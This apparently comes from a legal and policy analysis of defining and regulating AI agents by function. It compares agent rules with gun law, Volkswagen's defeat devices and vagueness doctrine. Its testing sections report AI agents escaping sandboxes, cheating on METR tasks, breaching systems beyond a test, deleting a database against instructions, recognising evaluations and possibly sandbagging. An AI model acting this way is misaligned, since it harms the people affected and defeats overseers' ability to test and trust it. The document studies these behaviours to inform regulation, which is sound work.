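The reasoning also requires a user to whom a court can attribute the act. No customer had sent OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If an agent cannot be "whoever" under the CFAA, and no person intended the access, the statute may apply to nobody. AB 316 would probably not close this gap, because it removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove intention. A negligence claim would fit better here, since it requires carelessness rather than intent.

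### What liability covers, and where it stops

Because negligence law starts from the harm, it can cover cases that most AI rules so far would miss, such as a grocery script that empties a bank account, a model trained with slightly less compute than a threshold, or a renamed version of Mender. It lists no features, so a company cannot escape it by removing one. Liability is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so each company has to work out what care its product needs, and it usually knows more about that than a legislature does. The EU is extending a stricter form of liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for certain harm from defective software without proof of negligence. Nannini and colleagues expect agent providers to face this directive, among other laws. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

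But somebody has to know about the harm and be able to prove its cause. An applicant whom Deskhand ranked 212th receives a rejection letter and has no reason to suspect that the ranking was faulty. Even a victim who knows about the harm may face a model developer, a scaffold maker and a customer who each blame the others. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many hands problem. Duties to test and keep records before anyone complains, like those in the AI Act, are more useful in these cases.

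Damages also come too late for harm that money can't reverse, such as deaths from an attack on a power grid. Liability helps with such harm only if the prospect of a lawsuit makes a company more careful beforehand. That prospect deters a company less if it is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning that it couldn't pay the full damages. Suppose Mender's maker is worth $20 million, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that Mender will cause a blackout costing $2 billion. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $10 million of damage a year (0.5 per cent of $2 billion). But the company can pay at most $20 million, so the safeguard would save it only $100,000 a year in expected damages. A company that considered only its own losses would not buy the safeguard.

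Courts can sometimes grant an injunction before harm occurs, but they want evidence about the particular danger. Amazon argued that the Assistant created security risks, but the Ninth Circuit found its evidence limited. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. A plaintiff who feared a rare catastrophe from an agent that had so far behaved well would have even less evidence.

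A legislature could make the threat of liability more effective by requiring companies to insure against the damage their agents may do. If Mender's maker needed $2 billion of cover, the insurer would charge for the risk, and the safeguard would pay for itself through a lower premium if the insurer could judge how well it worked. But the law would have to state which companies need insurance, because it could not sensibly demand $2 billion of cover from everyone who writes a grocery script. The legislature would therefore still have to define a class of dangerous agents.

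## Testing whether a system has the regulated capability

If a law defines dangerous agents by what they can do, someone has to test products before an insurer or licensing office can apply the definition. President Biden's 2023 order used training compute instead because there was no agreed test. Researchers have since built many tests, but few were designed to decide whether a law applies.

Some functions hardly need testing. The rule imagined for the coding agent Mender covered programs that can alter live software without approval, and an inspector can largely settle whether an agent can do this by reading its permissions. Skills are harder to establish. If the legislature added a rule for agents that "can take control of a company's network without human help", an inspector could not look up that ability in a data sheet.

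### Four choices that decide the result

A tester first chooses tasks, perhaps twenty imitation company networks with known weaknesses. If the networks are too easy, nearly every agent passes, and if they resemble published exercises, the model may have seen the solutions in training. The tester then chooses a scaffold and tools. An agent with a command line and a good scanning program will get further than one that can only read web pages. The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the system by improving the prompts, allowing more reasoning and repeating attempts. Finally, the tester sets a pass mark.

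Changing only the number of attempts can reverse a test's result. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network once in every forty tries on average. A tester who runs it ten times has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.975^10), while one who runs it a hundred times has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. An attacker may be able to run it thousands of times.

Elicitation also involves deciding whether to leave the model's safeguards on. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products that differ only in their safeguards, as the version 5 products did. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can do with the model, while testing with them off measures what somebody could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights. If a statute uses only the words "capable of", the tester has to guess which of these abilities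 the law covers.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities tend to be vague. Anthropic's safety policy uses two for chemical and biological risk, both defined by function. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

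For Mythos 5.2, graders assessed reports that teams had written with the model's help. They estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have met it. A company can run its own policy without a stated pass mark because it can choose to be cautious, but a licence applicant needs to know the pass mark before the test.

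### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore each game to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on ARC Prize's standard setup.

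ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups when discussing the model's predecessor. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

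| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a law covered any agent that scored at least 50 per cent. On the standard setup, it would cover GPT-6 Astra at the three highest settings and exempt it at the other three, although the weights are the same. On the adapted setup, it would cover the model at every setting. A company that could choose its own test conditions could therefore choose whether to be regulated. China's draft export entries for agents rely on benchmark scores, so they would need to specify a setup.

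OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about the test setup for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site The Decoder, Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that, with access to two features of OpenAI's own interface, Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at about 30 per cent. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair.

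A buyer comparing models should prefer ARC Prize's approach, but a regulator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a model should test it in the best setup the attacker could obtain, which favours OpenAI's approach. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the harness (or scaffold). On ARC Prize's own setups, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 per cent in July 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, so the model mattered a great deal too. Capability depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a later scaffold may get more out of the same weights than any available on the day of the test.

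### Time horizons as a legal threshold

A legislature can learn little from a score on puzzle games about whether an agent can work unsupervised for long. A more relevant measure is the time horizon used by METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent succeeds at half the time. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much sooner than a person would, so the horizon does not measure how long the agent runs.

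METR estimates how long people need for each task, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The 50 per cent success rate that defines the horizon is a convention, and a law might reasonably choose another. A business that relies on an agent wants a success rate near 99 per cent, but an agent that succeeds at a cyberattack one time in five is already dangerous.

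The estimates are very uncertain for the strongest models. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a law had required a licence above 24 hours, this test could not have settled whether Mythos Preview needed one. The test would have given a clearer answer for a threshold of eight hours, because the whole interval lies above it.

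Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. METR (2026) reports having only about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and says that the choice of tasks often produces an error of a factor of two in either direction. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take people 16 hours or more. The upper limit of 55 hours therefore comes from extending the curve beyond METR's longest task.

METR also revises the measure. In January 2026 it introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software, then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but a model close to a legal threshold could have crossed it without changing. A statute would have to specify which version of the test applies.

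How cheating is scored can change the result even more. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. For a law on autonomous work, counting cheating as failure seems right, because the agent did not do the work. But a law on agents that evade restrictions should treat the same runs as evidence that the agent can evade them.

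Testers also miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats the counts as a lower bound. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure.

By June 2026 METR's tasks could no longer set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the model's limit. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

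In November, METR published its judgement that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, and stressed its uncertainty. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. That may be acceptable for voluntary testing, but a licensing office would need its own right of access. It would also need more staff than METR, which warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures some models late and skips others.

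### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Tests of dangerous skills can do damage. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access and arranging to monitor tests as they ran.

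*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids this danger. An inspector reads the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that runs the agent, without giving the agent a task. The inspector then scores the code for impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and oversight, meaning how people can supervise it. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit for building agents, and on selected applications.

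The method would give Mender a high score for impact, because the code lets the agent install programs on live servers. The score for oversight would depend on whether the code stops for approval before each installation. Two inspectors should usually agree about this, and they could finish the inspection before Mender went on sale. The result would not depend on which puzzle games the underlying model could solve.

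Code inspection doesn't measure skill, however. A weak model and a strong one in the same scaffold would get the same score, even if only the strong one could get around a network restriction. The score also describes the product as the inspector received it, so it may no longer apply once a customer connects another tool.

Another way to grade autonomy is by the role left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels:

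| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in for risky actions or when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches and can stop the agent |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability, and suggests that an outside body could certify it. This fits products better than Osmond and Jego's claim that autonomy has no levels. Mender is at level 4 if a person must approve each installation and at level 5 if not. If customers can turn the approval step off, a law that depends on what a product *can* do should place Mender at level 5.

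Approvals given within seconds are as much of a problem with AI agents as with autonomous weapons. An inspector would have to watch people at work or read the logs to find out whether an approver was really just an observer, so a level 4 certificate would confirm only that the product requests approval.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a system does when someone tries to get it to perform a task. By contrast, the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database did so after he had told it not to act. The risk of such accidents depends on a system's propensity to act this way, which in the latest models can diverge widely from its capability.

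Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is also better than Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities. In the five months between the two Mythos releases, the ability to do damage rose while the tendency to reach outside the sandbox fell to about a twelfth.

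Mythos 5.2 would count as the more dangerous model under a rule based on capability, but as much the safer one under a rule based on this propensity. The right rule depends on the harm. A criminal tells the agent what to do, so the agent's skill matters most, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove its restraint with further training. For a company that leaves an agent running overnight on its own servers, propensity matters at least as much as skill. A law that uses the word "can" for both cases gives developers no credit for making an agent less likely to cause accidents.

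Propensity is hard to turn into a legal limit. The 3.1 per cent comes from a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened on purpose, so it is not an estimate of how often the model oversteps in ordinary work. The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is probably not meaningful, because even with 1,000 scenarios, chance alone gives each figure a margin of about one percentage point either way. The margin is much wider for AISI's result of nine out of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

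### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

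A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic tries to measure how often the suspicion matters by examining the model's internal activity during audits. An automated judge then scores each transcript for whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema finds the wording of the result confusing and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a figure such as 3.1 per cent for the effect of awareness.

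Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the exercise from AISI's July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because only better training would make the agent safer after release.

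Car regulators met a similar problem in 2015, when American officials found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Engineers had written the software to do this, so the authorities could punish the company. A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training without anyone at the company developing it intending this, and a ban on deliberate cheating would not apply.

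When a model suspects that it is being tested, this undermines good results more than bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed that it was in a simulation. A developer's objection that nobody should judge a model by what it does in a game would be weak in this case, because Mythos 5 had also mistaken real people for simulated ones.

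Awareness of being tested could also distort capability tests if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's December 2025 trends report, says that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that AISI had no evidence at the time that they did it spontaneously. After a year, that finding may be out of date, and a model that recognises nearly every test meets one of the conditions for sandbagging.

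### What a regulator could certify today

These methods support some official statements about an agent much better than others.

| Statement | Evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| This version can install software without approval | Code and settings | Small, until somebody changes the tools or permissions |
| It can break into this type of network | A success that another tester can repeat | Small, if testers rule out cheating |
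| It cannot break into this type of network | Repeated failures in the best known setup | After 100 failures, the success rate could still be about 3 per cent, and a better scaffold could raise it |
| Its time horizon is 16 hours | METR's tasks and curve | Often a factor of two either way, and more for the strongest models |
| It rarely leaves its sandbox | Frequency in staged scenarios | Unknown in real use if the model recognises tests |

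A regulator can show that an agent has a dangerous skill much more reliably than it can show that the agent lacks one. This is a problem for a licensing law, because companies will mostly ask for certificates that their products fall outside it. The legislature could instead base coverage on an agent's permissions, which an inspector can read, and use skill tests only to add duties. An agent with permission to alter other people's computers would then be covered even if tests found no dangerous skill.

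Any certificate would also have to name the model, scaffold, tools and permissions tested, and lapse when any of them changed. If each new test took ten working days, the length of METR's access to Mythos 5.1, a company that changed Mender's model every month would spend nearly half its time waiting for a certificate. Exempting minor updates would shorten the wait, but the legislature would then have to define a minor update.

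## Courts, vagueness and design-arounds

A company can stay outside a licensing law without a certificate by arguing in court that the law's wording does not cover its product, or by changing the product until it doesn't. Courts do not appear to have ruled yet on a statutory definition of AI agents. American gun law is a useful comparison because Congress has defined weapons by function since 1934 and manufacturers have designed around its definitions for decades. The Supreme Court recently decided two cases on such definitions, with opposite outcomes.

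### Bump stocks and the trigger

The National Firearms Act of 1934 restricts machineguns, which it defines as weapons that automatically fire more than one shot, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle is outside this definition because, although it loads the next cartridge by itself, the shooter has to release the trigger and pull it again for each shot.

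A bump stock replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with a plastic casing that lets the rest of the rifle slide. The shooter rests a finger on a ledge in front of the trigger and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. When the rifle fires, the recoil drives it backward, away from the finger, and the trigger resets. The forward push then brings the trigger back against the finger, and the rifle fires again. An ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute from a semi-automatic rifle, and a professional sport shooter up to 180. With a bump stock, the rate is 400 to 800, compared with 700 to 950 for the army's M16.

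The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machineguns. Then in October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks to kill 58 people within minutes. ATF reversed its position the following year and ordered owners to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued.

In *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court (2024) ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the physical movement of the trigger that fires the gun. With a bump stock, the trigger still moves and resets for every shot, so each shot requires a separate function of the trigger. Thomas added that the firing is not automatic, because the shooter must maintain the right forward pressure.

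In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor read the phrase as the shooter's act that starts the firing. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the words to Congress in 1934, had explained them as "a single pull of the trigger". Sotomayor also saw no real difference between pushing a rifle forward and holding down the trigger of an M16, since both apply steady pressure that keeps the gun firing.

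The dissent has better evidence of what the phrase meant in 1934. The majority's best point is that some people can bump fire an ordinary rifle without a device, and nobody thinks that makes the rifle a machinegun. Sotomayor replied that bump firing without a device takes far more strength and skill. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, thought that the Congress that wrote the law would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he considered the text clear and left it to Congress to change the law.

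An earlier kind of bump stock, the Akins Accelerator, had a spring that pushed the rifle forward. ATF classified it as a machinegun, and a federal appeals court upheld the classification in 2009. With the kind in Cargill's case, the shooter's arm pushed the rifle forward instead. Pushing involves no decision about any particular shot, but this small human contribution helped keep the product outside the definition of a machinegun.

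The decision soon helped makers of another device, the forced reset trigger. This trigger pushes itself forward after each shot, so steady pressure from the finger keeps the rifle firing. ATF had classified these triggers as machineguns too. In July 2024 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that they were not, and in May 2025 the Justice Department settled with a leading manufacturer and let it resume sales.

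### A pistol kit that takes 21 minutes

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold licences, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. Its definition of a firearm covers any weapon, including a starter gun, that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, counts as a firearm by itself. *Rule of Law*, by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting ATF, describes the 1968 wording as part of a response to manufacturers who sold guns while evading regulation.

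Companies later began selling kits of parts that buyers could turn into guns at home. Some sellers argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they didn't need a licence or have to run background checks on buyers. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of these untraceable "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to kits and unfinished frames that people can readily complete.

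In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to that rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relies on how people use words for manufactured things. People call an unassembled IKEA table a table because its intended function is obvious. Under the Act, a starter gun counts as a weapon, although it fires blanks and takes up to an hour of work with a power tool to make it fire bullets. A person who had never seen Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit before turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes. Gorsuch reasoned that if a starter gun is readily convertible, so is that kit.

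The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned combinations of parts in other definitions but not in this one. Gorsuch answered that this makes the definition narrower than the others but doesn't mean it excludes every kit. He accepted that some kits may be too incomplete to count, and compared the problem to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The court did not have to decide how complete a kit must be.

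### Why only one phrase reached the substitute

Both statutes describe what a weapon does, and both have clauses against evasion, but such a clause can't extend beyond the function it refers to. The definition of a machinegun, for example, also includes parts intended for converting a weapon into one. That clause did not help ATF, because it does not cover a part that turns a rifle into something other than a machinegun.

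Expelling a projectile is a result, and it stays the same whether the gun arrives finished or as a kit. "A single function of the trigger" describes how a component produces a result, and the bump stock reached nearly a machine gun's rate of fire by moving the trigger differently. California's definitions of agentic AI had the same weakness because they required a system to break a goal into tasks. The rule imagined for the coding agent Mender, "can alter software on a live computer when no person has approved the alteration", mostly describes a result, though the word "approved" is its weak point.

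Congress could have defined machineguns by rate of fire, as Thomas pointed out. Any limit between 180 and 400 rounds a minute would have separated the fastest ordinary shooting in Sotomayor's figures from the slowest bump stock, though not from every case of bump firing by hand. Manufacturers might then have built devices that fired just below the limit.

Procedure also contributed to the different results. The kit sellers argued that ATF's rule was invalid for every kit, so one kit that the statute clearly covered was enough to defeat them. Cargill's case concerned only bump stocks, which ATF had long called lawful. *Loper Bright*, the ruling against deference to agencies, came two weeks after the decision in Cargill's case. Skadden's *Prequel to Loper Bright Shows What Decisions May Look Like* (2024) treats the bump stock decision as a preview of how judges will now read statutes. An AI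 regulator should therefore not expect courts to let it broaden a narrow definition after an accident.

### Four ways around a rule on agents

Mender's maker could respond to the licensing rule in at least four ways and still give customers an agent that changes live software by itself. Each would probably cost much less than Nvidia's redesign of its chips to avoid export controls. The table pairs each response with wording a legislature could use in reply.

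| Change to the product | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| An approval click that nobody exercises | An approval counts only if the person saw the specific action, had time to judge it and could refuse |
| Planner, tools and passwords come from different companies | Products offered for use together count as one system |
| Access to live servers is off at delivery | A system has every ability that its user can readily switch on |
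| The agent behaves better during tests | Behaviour in normal use may not be materially worse than in tests |

**The approval click.** If a law doesn't define approval, a court might count clicks as the majority in Cargill's case counted movements of the trigger, because each click is a separate human act. Data protection law already addresses token approval for decisions about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company can't avoid the restriction by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. California's privacy regulations have a similar test, which businesses must meet from January 2027. These rules could apply to the office agent Deskhand when it ranks job applicants,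 but usually not to Mender when it installs a program. For agents in general, the wording in the table is only a proposal.

A regulator can check how much time reviewers have more easily than whether they are paying attention. If one employee has to approve 2,000 of Mender's commands in an eight-hour shift, the employee has about 14 seconds for each. To check attention, a regulator could borrow a method from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. Mender's maker could mix harmful test commands, which would never be run, into the real requests, and the approval step would count only if reviewers rejected most of the test commands.

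**Splitting the product.** California's SB 1106 required a system to have all three listed abilities, so companies could have avoided the definition by having one sell the planner and another sell the tools. Some older laws cover products split in this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the parts of a weapon "together or separately", and American law on bombs and similar devices covers combinations of parts from which somebody can readily assemble one. ATF's 2022 rule also lets officials consider the instructions, tools and marketing that come with an unfinished gun frame. Senator Warner's draft bill would extend an agent's duties to any other agent it passes work to, but no AI law in force appears to treat separately sold components as one agent.

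Such a clause needs a limit. ATF accepts that it cannot regulate a trigger or a barrel sold alone, and web browsers and command lines are likewise components of many products besides AI agents. The phrase "offered for use together" would cover companies that market their products jointly or publish instructions for combining them. It would not cover unrelated developers who each publish a general-purpose component, so in those cases the law could regulate only whoever assembles the agent.

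Radio scanners are a closer precedent for an agent with a disabled tool than a starter gun with a blocked barrel. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to refuse approval to scanners that could receive mobile phone calls, or that users could readily alter to do so. Under the commission's rules, such alterations include clipping a wire, replacing a plug-in chip and programming a chip with an access code. A manufacturer therefore can't sell a scanner with the forbidden function merely locked.

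Nobody has enacted an equivalent for agents, and copying the word "converted" from the Gun Control Act would cover too much, because nearly every chatbot can readily be converted into an agent. A programmer can connect a language model to a command line and run it in a loop in perhaps the time it takes to build a Polymer80 pistol. The wording in the table is narrower because it covers only abilities that the maker has already built and the user can switch on. The law would need separate duties for customers who add their own abilities.

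Volkswagen's diesel software detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and it turned the pollution controls down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models with portable measuring equipment and reported in 2014 that one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

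American regulations already banned "defeat devices", defined by function as design elements that sense driving conditions and make emission controls less effective in normal use. The definition has exceptions, such as protecting the engine, and does not require proof of intent to cheat. It covered software that its drafters had never seen, but it did not help anyone find that software. The affected cars had been passing official tests since the 2009 models, and the discrepancy was discovered only when someone measured emissions on the road.

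The EU has since added road tests. From September 2017, new car models could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests, and the EU later tightened that ratio. An agent law could similarly limit the ratio of an agent's violation rate in real use to its rate in tests. If Mender exceeded its permissions in one of every 1,000 test runs and eight of every 1,000 real ones, its ratio of eight would exceed a limit of two. This proposal would require access to customers' logs, which may contain confidential code.

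A limit on measured behaviour also suits agents better than a ban on defeat devices would. Models learn during training to recognise tests, so a company could argue that a difference between their behaviour in tests and in use is not a "design element". A ban that also covered learned behaviour would require a guarantee that developers can't yet give.

### When functional wording is too vague

Words such as "readily" and "materially" close gaps in a law, but they make it harder to tell what the law covers. The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process allows American courts to strike down a federal law as void for vagueness if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving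 a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess whether it was risky enough. The court did not object to laws that apply such a standard to what a person actually did. This suggests that an agent law should apply its standards to a product's actual tools and settings, not to how agents of its kind typically behave.

ATF's rule on kits survived a Supreme Court challenge in 2025 but then failed on vagueness in a lower court. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that O'Connor, the judge in the forced reset case, declared the rule's main definitions unconstitutional in August 2026. ATF used eight factors, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, to judge whether somebody could "readily" finish an item, and it could add others. According to The Firearm Blog's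 *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, O'Connor wrote that the test came down to "guesswork and intuition". He also objected that an item becomes regulated at "some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished gun. The Supreme Court had left this problem, Gorsuch's heap problem, for later cases, but O'Connor treated it as a constitutional defect.

The ruling comes from one trial judge, and its injunction protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation. O'Connor also relied on the right to bear arms, which has no obvious counterpart for coding agents. Courts generally tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because a company can ask the regulator what a rule means. But the wording that let ATF regulate the kits also exposed its rule to this challenge. An agent law that used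 "readily" would be open to the same challenge, especially if it carried prison sentences. Courts may read even a valid criminal statute narrowly under the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in favour of the accused, as in the case of Perplexity's shopping agent.

A legislature could reduce the risk by adding a number. For example, it could define "readily" to mean that users can switch on an ability within an hour without rewriting source code. A company could then design a procedure that takes 61 minutes, but this would inconvenience its customers, so it is a less attractive design-around than slowing the links on a chip.

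Vague terms also give officials discretion, which they may use differently after a disaster. ATF repeatedly called bump stocks lawful, then gave owners 90 days to give them up or face prosecution. Political pressure on an AI regulator could be just as strong after an agent caused a blackout. A statute could let developers ask for a written ruling on a product and forbid the agency to punish anyone who relied on the ruling before the agency withdrew it.

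Small developers have the most to gain from such rulings. The 2015 draft on intrusion software was so broad that Google expected to need thousands of licences, but Google had lawyers and engineers to study it. If a legal opinion on whether a product counts as an agent costs $20,000, that is 4 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500,000, and 0.004 per cent for one that earns $500 million. Exempting small companies would remove this cost, but it would also exempt Mender's maker, regardless of what Mender can do to a hospital's servers. Free rulings with a deadline would cost the public more than an exemption, but would keep the duty in place for the products that need it.
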